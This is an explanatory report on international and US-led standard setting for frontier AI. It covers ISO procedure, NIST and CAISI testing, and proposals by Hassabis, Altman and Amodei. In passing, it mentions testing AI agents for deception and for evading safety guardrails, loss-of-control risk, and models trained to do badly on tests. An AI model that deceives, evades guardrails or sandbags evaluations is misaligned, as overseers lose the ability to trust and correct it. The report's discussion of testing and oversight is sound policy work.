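# Who sets the standards for frontier AI: US-led standard setting and international governance

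## What is a standard for frontier AI, and who can set one?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States, build these models, and people in nearly every country use them or are affected by how others use them. Standards for frontier AI are agreed ways of describing, testing and securing these models. Governments, companies and international organizations are writing such standards, but they disagree about who should lead. In 2026 the heads of the leading US companies proposed that the United States lead, while the United Nations, China and several groups of other states were developing their own arrangements.

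Each law or proposal defines "frontier model" differently, and part of the American definition is secret. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models" (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A foreign regulator who wanted to copy the American definition would therefore have difficulty finding out what it is.

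In everyday speech, "standard" means roughly the same as "rule", but trade lawyers distinguish the two. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a standard is voluntary and a technical regulation is mandatory. ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) notes that people often confuse them. Conformity assessment is the check that a product meets either one, according to *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a training text from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The agreement was written for goods ("industrial and agricultural products", in the words of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*), and lawyers could dispute whether a model that customers reach over the internet is a good. The vocabulary is useful either way, with a standard being an agreed specification or test method that binds only where a law, a contract or a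 market rule requires it.

### From a specification to a condition of sale

Nobody could apply a hypothetical requirement to "test the model for help with biological weapons before release" without also knowing whom the model might be helping, what to compare that help with, and how much help is too much.

A technical specification answers those questions. Researchers use the word "uplift" for what people can do with an AI model beyond what they could do without it, and they often measure it with a randomised trial, as in medicine. The specification here might have eighty people with no laboratory training attempt a harmless procedure that stands in for a dangerous one. Forty, chosen at random, would get the model and the rest an ordinary search engine. The specification would also have to state where the trial happens. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*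 (2025) treats the skill needed to carry out complex protocols as one of the main barriers to a novice making a biological weapon. If that is right, a written quiz could fail to measure the skill that matters most.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, is preparing a real document of this general kind. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft on how to evaluate uplift and asked for comments by 22 February 2027. NIST's notice, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI" for "Super Intelligence", the term that President Trump told federal agencies in September to use in place of "AI".

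Suppose that in the test, four of the forty people without the model finish the procedure, and ten of the forty with it. The specification has to define whether a rise from 10 to 25 percent counts as a failure, because no laboratory can settle that by measuring more carefully. The set-up matters as well. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment of a frontier model should disclose: which system the testers examined, what tools and surrounding software it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results. Testers who can use the model only with its safeguards in place will learn about the safeguards but little about the model itself. Developers therefore often give US government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security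 Testing With Google DeepMind* reports.

This checking is called conformity assessment. The developer can do it alone, hire an outside assessor or submit the model to a government laboratory. If the model passes, the assessor issues a certificate stating that a specific version of the model stayed under a specific threshold on a given date. The certificate does not cover later versions or other dangers.

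Everything up to this point is voluntary. The requirement gains legal force when a legislature passes a market-access rule, under which nobody may sell the model or offer it for use in the country without the certificate. The specification need not change. A government can also partly enforce the requirement as a customer, by refusing to buy models that have not passed. The US government has moved toward this through an agreement between NIST and the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluations at the purchasing stage.

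A second country that wants the same protection can repeat the trial with eighty novices, or it can accept the first country's certificate as equivalent to its own. Mutual recognition is an agreement to accept each other's certificates. It saves the developer months of work, but the second country risks relying on testers who are incompetent or dishonest. For a country with no testing laboratory, though, the realistic alternative may be not to check at all.

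In the United States, the chain currently ends at testing. The June order offers developers a voluntary framework for giving the government up to 30 days of access to their models before release, and it explicitly says that it does not create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not mention testing, and that the only purpose it gives for the 30 days is identifying which models it covers.

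### The kinds of standard-setter

Government institutes have done much of the practical work so far. The main American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. Its NIST web page now gives it a third name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but still lists some assessments under "CAISI". The new name presumably comes from the September order on terminology described in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

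By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It had testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements are voluntary, as are the standards it helps industry write. CAISI is also an advocate for American interests, and its stated tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. Other countries may therefore be wary of the institution even if they trust its measurements. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, also tests models and has run joint evaluations with CAISI. OpenAI credits the two institutes' work, including on biological misuse, with concrete improvements to its systems.

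A legislature, unlike an institute, can make a requirement binding. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. But legislators seldom have the expertise to write a test protocol, and a protocol written into a statute is slow to change, so laws tend to state the duty and leave the method to others.

Industry bodies often set standards for frontier AI. OpenAI helped found two: the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, and the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. NIST describes the general American approach to standards as "private sector-led", so this is the usual route in the United States and no special favour to AI companies. The companies know their models better than anyone, but they are also helping to write the standards they will be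 assessed against.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set formal international standards for AI through a shared committee called SC 42. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country. The US member of ISO is ANSI, a private organization.

Under ISO's procedure for international standards, a proposal first goes to the relevant committee for a three-month vote. A simple majority of the participating members must approve it, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts. A working group then writes a draft. Its members sit as independent experts rather than national delegates, so a company's engineers can have considerable influence at this stage. The committee comments on successive drafts until it reaches consensus. Every national member can then take part in a three-month vote with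 comments, and after that in a two-month yes-or-no vote.

To pass each of the last two votes, a draft needs the support of at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. The United States and Kenya have one vote each. If the committee has 30 participating members and 60 votes are cast, the draft needs at least 20 yes votes from those members, and it fails if 16 or more of the 60 votes are negative.

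A proposed standard that fails its first vote can still be adopted. ISO/IEC 29500, a document format that the American company Microsoft had developed, lost its first vote in September 2007. The national bodies then met to work through the comments and had 30 days to change their votes. Enough of them did so for the format to become an international standard. Quality Digest reported that in the second count, 75 percent of participating members were in favour and 14 percent of all votes were against.

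The weakness of this route is that it is slow. The three ballots alone take eight months, not counting drafting. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and the next version, GLM-5.3, less than two months later, on 14 August. This doesn't rule out ISO and IEC, since a good test method can outlast the models it tests, but someone must first have a method worth standardizing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice with a comment deadline of March 2026, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

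The remaining kind of standard setter is the intergovernmental body, whose members are states. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has a study group that works on AI benchmarks, and 29 countries have signed an agreement to set up the China-initiated World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Such bodies can speak for governments in a way that ISO cannot, but their standards affect developers only if member states write them into national law or developers choose to follow them.

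### Three forms of fragmentation

Governance is fragmented when several bodies govern the same matter with different rules or members, and none has final authority. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* calls AI governance "increasingly fragmented", which few people would dispute. The term covers at least three complaints, each with its own remedy.

One complaint is that the rules differ between markets. The European Union imposes legal duties, while the US government invites cooperation, so a developer that sells in both faces two sets of expectations for the same model. Tests can also differ in their details. If one country runs its uplift trial on complete novices and another on biology graduates, the same model might pass in the first and fail in the second, and neither country would learn much from the other's result. A common specification would help,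 and mutual recognition might too.

Another is about overlapping forums, where several bodies with some of the same members discuss the same thing. There were many examples in the summer of 2026. The G7 leaders met AI executives in Évian in mid-June. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, the ITU opened its own AI summit there on 7 July, and China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference began in Shanghai on 17 July. At the ITU summit, one workshop discussed the agency's benchmarking work while a Chinese state academy launched a separate initiative to pool the world's evaluation resources.

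Responsibilities also overlap within governments. The June order made the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency the leads on access to frontier models, and left NIST with a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new arrangement would connect to CAISI's testing or run alongside it. Harmonising the rules would not remove these overlaps, because the bodies involved would still have to agree on who does what.

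The third complaint is that the forums leave some states and risks uncovered. The Global Dialogue includes all 193 UN members, but it is a place for discussion, and its present mandate allows for only one more session, in May 2027. A state outside the smaller groups may have a seat there but no part in writing or running tests. Some risks are also left out, because a condition of sale doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published, touches on internal use because the developers that signed it promise to be able to shut models down during training and internal operation, but companies that did not sign have made no such promise.

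### Few hosts, many affected

Countries argue about standards for most traded products, but the argument is sharper for frontier AI because so few countries host its developers. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, which leaves around a tenth for everyone else, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI cited by Tanner and colleagues. Computing power is an imperfect proxy for where developers are based (France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere), but a more exact measure is very unlikely to reverse the pattern.

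A country that dislikes the maker's safety rules for an ordinary product can ban it. Banning a badly wired toaster protects residents from that toaster, but banning a frontier model protects them much less. A pathogen or cyberattack that somebody develops abroad with the model's help can still cross the border, and anyone can copy a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. So a country without developers of its own has an interest in how other countries test models, but very little power over it. The Paris signatories start from the premise that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact".

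Leaders drew opposite conclusions from this at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Trump said the United States would not help build what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to *Roundup* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted countries to build the capacity to audit models themselves and not "depend on a handful of private actors".

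The day before, leaders had issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. Twenty-one countries and the European Commission backed its demands for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States and China were not among the backers (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). Together they hold about nine-tenths of the computing power the UN panel counted.

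### Chronology

- **November 2023:** At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, among them the United States and China, and the European Union sign a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- **November 2024:** The United States hosts the first meeting of an international network of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs the order that creates a voluntary framework for government access to frontier models before release.
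- **July 2026:** All 193 UN member states meet in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and 29 countries sign the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai.
- **21–22 September 2026:** Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission call for mandatory testing of frontier models; Trump rejects global control of AI at the UN.
- **9 November 2026:** Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, sign the Paris Declaration. Neither the United States nor China signs.
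- **December 2026:** NIST's draft on measuring uplift is open for comment.

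## What would a US-led standards body do?

At the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies and heads of government discussed over lunch an international forum, possibly led by the United States, that would set global standards for advanced models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed the idea and was the first company head to speak. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang of Meta also attended, as did President Trump, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi of Egypt and the leaders of France, Britain, Germany, Canada and South Korea. The public account of the conversation comes largely from OpenAI officials, as reported in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). One of them, Chris Lehane, said that countries and businesses were "coalescing" around the idea,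 though OpenAI has an interest in reporting support for its own proposal.

The other governments had a new reason to listen, because the Trump administration had shut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models the previous week over security concerns. Lehane said the hope was that common standards would be a "pathway to helping to ensure ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". So from the outset the forum was meant both to make models safer and to give foreign customers some assurance that the US government would not suddenly cut off their access.

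Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 leaders created after the financial crisis and which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. A forum on that model would be a fairly modest institution. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and its recommendations take effect only when members write them into their own rules.

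By mid-July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called their prescriptions "remarkably similar", which is true of outside testing before release. They differ much more on who would have final authority and what a foreign government would get.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis gave the most detailed description of the institution in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July. The United States would found a federally overseen "Standards Body", either as a public-private partnership or as a self-regulatory organisation. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would have to hire world-class researchers and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios, in *Google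 DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that independent members would hold the majority and would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He left open who would appoint the independent members, which seems at least as important as their number, since experts chosen by the labs would answer to different people from experts chosen by Congress.

The body would pick a set of benchmarks, meaning tests with scored answers, and set a threshold on each. A model that meets the thresholds is "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab". Some other proposals, including Amodei's from June, use the computing power spent on training instead. A developer knows its computing budget before training starts but can't get a benchmark score until it has a model to test, so a benchmark definition cannot easily trigger duties during training. However,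 benchmarks measure the abilities people are worried about, whereas a developer with better algorithms can reach the same ability with less computing power and stay below a computing threshold. A developer could also stay below a benchmark threshold by training the model to do badly on the chosen tests, or by never running them, so the body would need the right to run them itself.

Frontier Labs would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, with help from the US National Labs and federal agencies where national security is at stake. Hassabis suggests checking AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. Reviewers would also check for good practice, such as watermarks on AI-generated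 images and reasoning that humans can read.

A laboratory trial with eighty novices would be hard to recruit, run and analyse within the thirty-day limit, so the review would probably rely on automated tests. These become outdated quickly, and Hassabis wants the body to replace old ones perhaps every quarter. The body would first develop tests in consultation with the labs, and later build "held-out" tests that the labs never see and so cannot train for. The labs would therefore help design the tests while the body is still trying to earn its reputation.

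The protocol would be voluntary at first. Once it has proved "effective and robust", Frontier Models would have to pass it before anyone could deploy them in the US market. Hassabis expects this change to follow quickly but does not say who would judge whether the protocol works, so a lab that opposes the requirement could try to delay it by pointing to more flaws. The body would only encourage the other practices he lists, including strong internal cybersecurity and vetting key staff.

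If the dangers grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs. This is the least developed part of the plan. A release rule can delay a launch, but it doesn't give anyone control over training. Rival companies that agree to slow down may also run into competition law. Presumably in part for this reason, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support.

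The rules would apply to Frontier-class models from any country, whether or not their developers publish the weights. A Chinese company that wanted American customers would face the same test as Google. The rules would work reasonably well for models that customers reach through the developer's own servers. If a model with published weights failed, the body could keep American cloud companies from offering it but could hardly stop people from downloading it. The plan is weakest against a threat Hassabis himself described to Axios, that within 18 months the most dangerous capabilities could be in open-source models beyond any government's control.

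The condition also applies only to the US market. Under the plan, a company whose model failed the American test could still sell it in Brazil or Indonesia, unless those countries adopted the test or Washington restricted the export. Hassabis calls the US effort a "strong starting point" for shared international standards and hopes it will spur a global consensus. He briefed European officials before publishing, but the plan gives foreign governments no seat on the board and no vote on the tests.

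### How FINRA works

Hassabis's model for the standards body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms, which buy and sell securities for customers. The industry pays for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

FINRA is a private body funded by the securities industry, but most of its power comes from the law. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. FINRA drafts rules for its members, and the SEC must approve most of them before they take effect. FINRA's staff inspect the firms, and it can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. A firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

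To copy this for AI, Congress would have to require every Frontier Lab to belong to the new body, and a federal agency would have to fill the SEC's role by approving the test protocol and hearing appeals from labs whose models failed. Hassabis mentions federal oversight but doesn't name an agency.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by two former government AI officials and a digital policy specialist, supports the general form but lists several ways it could go wrong. One is that the body could depend on money from the companies it oversees. Before the 2008 crisis, the companies that issued bonds also paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings turned out far too generous. FINRA guards against this by requiring that public members of its board outnumber industry members, though public members can also acquire conflicts of interest over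 time.

A second problem is that a body testing unreleased models from every frontier lab would regularly produce findings valuable to national security, which FINRA's inspections of financial firms do not. This would make it a prime target for foreign spies. It would have to classify some results, which would limit how much of its work outsiders could check.

A frontier AI body might also have only five or ten members, whereas FINRA oversees thousands of firms. Few of those firms could damage FINRA by leaving, even if the law allowed them to. As long as membership in the AI body is voluntary, a lab that pays a fifth of the body's budget can threaten to leave over a test it dislikes.

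The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would separate three jobs: writing the specifications, maintaining the testing equipment and carrying out the evaluations. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools but not for writing the specifications. This looks like a good arrangement because computing power for large-scale tests is expensive, and companies could cover it without deciding what counts as safe. A committee that writes specifications costs little enough for a government or a foundation to fund. The separation would not give the testers a right to see the models, though. Companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to the proposal.

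### Altman's forum

Altman published his own proposal in the Financial Times on 1 July, two weeks before Hassabis published his. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would agree on standards, publish impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules".

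That last task distinguishes Altman's proposal from Hassabis's, which would use entry to the American market to influence developers. Altman would use access to American models to influence everyone else. According to Axios's summary, the forum would certify countries as well as companies.

It is unclear who could join. At Évian, Lehane spoke of a space for "the different democratic countries". Altman's article makes participation and compliance the test, and a government can comply with safety rules without being democratic. The International Atomic Energy Agency, one of his models, functioned during the Cold War with both superpowers as members. China might qualify under Altman's test, though it could not join a body limited to democracies. Altman wants the forum to "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing", but excluding China would leave out the main competitor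 of the companies the forum was meant to restrain.

The offer of access also depends on the US government, which has not promised anything. Companies sell the models, but the government showed in June that it can stop them from selling abroad. OpenAI itself agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to partners that the government had approved. Unless the United States bound itself not to do so, a country could follow every rule of the forum and still lose access through a Commerce Department order. A country also gives up less by staying outside the forum as freely downloadable models get closer to the frontier.

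SiliconANGLE calls enforcement "the open question". Inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant, but outsiders rarely see inside the data centres where companies train their models. Amodei's September essay offers a partial remedy, which is to use embedded evaluators. These are outside experts who work inside a lab with the access of an employee and report on whether the lab keeps its commitments. A forum could send these evaluators if the labs or their governments let them in.

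OpenAI has since gone further on what the rules should be than on how to implement them. On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, raised only as safeguards are proven. In *AI*, a newsletter post comparing their essay with one Amodei published the same day, Parekh (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman name no role for government and no means of enforcement.

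### Amodei's agency and coalition

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for a binding law modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft before they go into service. A qualified third party would have to test models above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable danger, the government could block the release or reverse it. The testers could be government employees or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights and report serious incidents promptly.

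Amodei's plan would have no voluntary phase, so no lab could opt out. But a law can lock in the wrong requirements, as Amodei acknowledges. Based on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, he thinks a rigid list would very likely lead companies to put 95 percent of their compliance effort into things that hardly matter, while missing some of the largest risks. This is a reason for the statute to name the four risks and leave the tests to a body that can revise them, which would bring his plan closer to Hassabis's.

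A federal agency would also be open to political pressure. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that the White House would control a regulator, so standard-setting and auditing should be independent. Amodei wants to limit the power to the four risks and to protect companies against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Such limits would also matter to foreign users, who have no vote and usually no standing in an American court.

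In November, Amodei (2026) asked for considerably more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Parekh sets out the details. Companies would assess a frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, since thieves can steal an unreleased model as easily as a released one. The government could stop a training run as well as a release. A qualified agency would hold back models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Amodei now prefers this method to limiting the computing power that companies use for research. Parekh thinks these powers together come close to requiring a licence to train a model.

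The speed limit would require a company to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes that the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days, as Parekh notes in an earlier post. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The gap shows how much less even a willing company will do alone when its competitors might not follow.

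In his June essay, Amodei proposed an international coalition of democracies. Members would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules so that a company could meet compatible standards everywhere. They would also share the economic benefits and defend one another against hostile uses of AI. In return, they would have to reject AI-powered repression and keep legal safeguards against it at home. Each country would keep authority over its own affairs, and others could join once they met the standards. Joining would be formally voluntary, but Amodei wants staying outside to become steadily less attractive.

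### The proposals side by side

| | Hassabis's body | Altman's forum | Amodei's agency and coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board with an independent majority, under US federal oversight | Government representatives, independent experts and others, with the United States leading | A US agency, or private testers that it authorises; the government can block a model |
| What binds | Nothing at first; later, a pass mark for entry to the US market | The loss of access for those who break the rules | US law from the start, and in the November version control over training as well |
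| What foreigners get | The same test for their models, and a possible basis for shared standards | Access to frontier models if they take part and comply | For coalition members, chips, compatible rules, economic benefits and mutual defence |
| Where other governments sit | Outside | In the forum, with unspecified powers | In the coalition, each with its own laws |

A country with no frontier developer, such as Chile, would benefit from American testing under Hassabis's plan without paying for it, because a company that had fixed a model for the US market would probably sell the same version in Chile. But Chile could not ask for a test of how safely the model answers medical questions in Spanish. Under Altman's plan it could at least raise the matter, though it would risk losing access if it fell out with the forum's leader. Amodei's coalition would ask the most of Chile, including export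 controls against China, a major trading partner. According to Parekh, Amodei also intends the November principles for laws outside the United States, so Chile could also pass its own version, but it would need testers and enough market power to make a developer cooperate.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies have meanwhile started work on a body of their own. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information reported its tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which relays that report without independent confirmation, the body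 would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive, and the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

In early December the Authority still appeared to be a plan, with no publicly reported launch, charter or chief executive. The companies had not missed their own deadline, but there were no public answers to the most important questions, including what the Authority could do to a lab that ignored it.

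It would also have no government oversight, which is a large change from the original idea. The labs first wanted a federal overseer, but dropped that proposal after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. At the end of September, the administration chose a lighter arrangement, a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

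A standards body modeled on FINRA, but without a regulator like the SEC behind it, would be a trade association that runs tests. It could still be useful. If three labs agreed on one incident form and one test protocol, governments could adopt them later, and insurers or large customers could demand a certified audit long before any law did. But a lab could leave whenever compliance became expensive, which is also when the public would most want it to stay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares while its chief executive proposed the rules.

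### Would it protect the incumbents?

In September, Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails. "The dispute is over who writes them, who gets to participate", he wrote, as quoted in The Straits Times.

The economic part of the objection is that a complicated certification process would favor large labs. Axios points out that they already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for it, while startups and open-source developers mostly do not. Delay would also hurt smaller developers more. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a young company with a single product would have nothing else to sell during a 30-day review. Smaller labs already faced a similar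 disadvantage in August, when the White House worked out a voluntary framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies and kept it private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the smaller labs were unhappy about it.

Hassabis answers that only Frontier-class models would need review, so startups and universities working below the threshold would be exempt. This answers the simplest version of the complaint, since a company that adapts a small model to read X-rays would have nothing to file.

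A capability threshold helps less with companies that are catching up. Suppose the body sets its threshold at a score of 80, and three companies have models above it. A year later, ten do. If the threshold stays at 80, seven smaller companies face the full process. If the body raises it to 95 to spare them, they may release models without testing that are as capable as those the body considered dangerous enough to test a year earlier. A model doesn't become less able to help with a pathogen when better models appear. So a body that takes safety seriously would have to keep at least some thresholds fixed, and the number of companies under review would grow.

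An exemption can also put a company at a disadvantage. Hassabis told Axios that the frontier label would be a "prestige kind of asset". If he is right, hospitals and ministries may come to prefer suppliers with the label, which an exempt company could get only by building a more powerful model than its customers need. The body could let such companies volunteer for a cheaper review and base its fees on revenue. This would not resolve Gomez's complaint about participation, because a firm below the threshold today has an interest in the tests it will face next year. Hassabis's plan would give open-source developers a place on the board but reserve none for smaller commercial labs or for foreign ones like Cohere.

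## What does the US government want from other countries?

Each of the companies' plans depends on the US government doing something it has not agreed to do. Hassabis's plan requires it to found and oversee a standards body, Altman's requires it to lead a forum and keep exports open, and Amodei's requires Congress to pass a binding law. The Trump administration's requests to other governments are mostly commercial. It wants them to buy American AI and help keep sensitive technology away from rivals. It would also like them to stop looking to international bodies for rules.

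The difference was plain at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, where Amodei asked governments to "establish common standards" for testing. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause it or to build new structures of global governance. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Read literally, this allows talks and even agreements between governments, but not a body with authority over American companies. The administration's other actions fit that reading fairly well.

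### Two meanings of "standard"

The third and final part of the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan deals with other countries. It calls for exporting American AI to allies, countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies and tightening export controls on computing power. The goal is to make American AI "the gold standard for AI worldwide" and to have allies build on it, according to the think tank CNAS (2025).

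Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, said that setting the gold standard means "winning on the merits", and he contrasted the American approach with "imposing global standards". A gold standard in this sense is a product that everybody wants, whereas the companies' plans use "standard" to mean a specification that everybody tests against. A hospital in Jakarta could use only American models even if nobody had agreed on how to test them.

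Exporting AI products can still spread US technical standards. The plan offers partners "full-stack" packages, which Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America says could include chips and servers, storage and cloud services, data pipelines, models, cybersecurity, and applications for uses such as education or agriculture. A ministry that buys a whole package also adopts its suppliers' technical choices. It probably also relies on whatever testing the developer did for its home market, and would have no say over those tests.

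In New Delhi, Kratsios announced AI programmes at several US agencies, including the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, and a new World Bank fund, all meant to help developing countries pay for American systems. A "Tech Prosperity Corps" would send technically skilled volunteers to the importing countries, and a National Champions Initiative would include those countries' own companies in the American package. This offer is more concrete than anything in the companies' plans, and Kratsios attached no conditions about model safety to it.

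The plan's position on international bodies is more mixed. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* quotes the plan's complaint that such bodies "have advocated for burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct that conflict with American values. The plan's 2025 recommendation was still to take part, because China might gain influence in these bodies if the United States stayed away. The complaint covers the UN, but also the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, where China has no vote.

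Officials have since talked less about influencing these bodies and more about rejecting them. The United States opposed the UN's Global Dialogue at a Security Council debate the day before its launch in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In New Delhi, Kratsios said the administration "totally" rejects global governance of AI. In June 2026, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau spoke of a "myth" of AI governance developing at the UN and at WAICO, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

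The United States still wants to shape international standards. CAISI remains responsible for ensuring American dominance of them, and Kratsios used the New Delhi speech to announce an "industry-led" initiative on standards for AI agents. The administration seems comfortable with specifications that companies write and others may adopt, but it objects when governments acting together could make them mandatory.

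### How much the June order asks of companies

The administration is reluctant to impose obligations at home too. Trump called off signing an AI executive order on 21 May 2026 because he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, in the newsletter binarybreakaway, 2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June. Its text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published in May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026).

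The signed order made few changes to the May draft, but it significantly shortened the government's maximum access to a covered model. The draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The other notable change added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies consult.

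According to BGR, the 30 days run until the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", who get it early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, might use its early access to find and fix software flaws that the model could help an attacker exploit. This gives defenders a useful head start, but it doesn't require anybody to decide whether the model is safe to release. A power company in Norway may well run the same software as one in Ohio. It would benefit from any fixes the software's maker published, but it would get the model early only if it also counted as a trusted partner.

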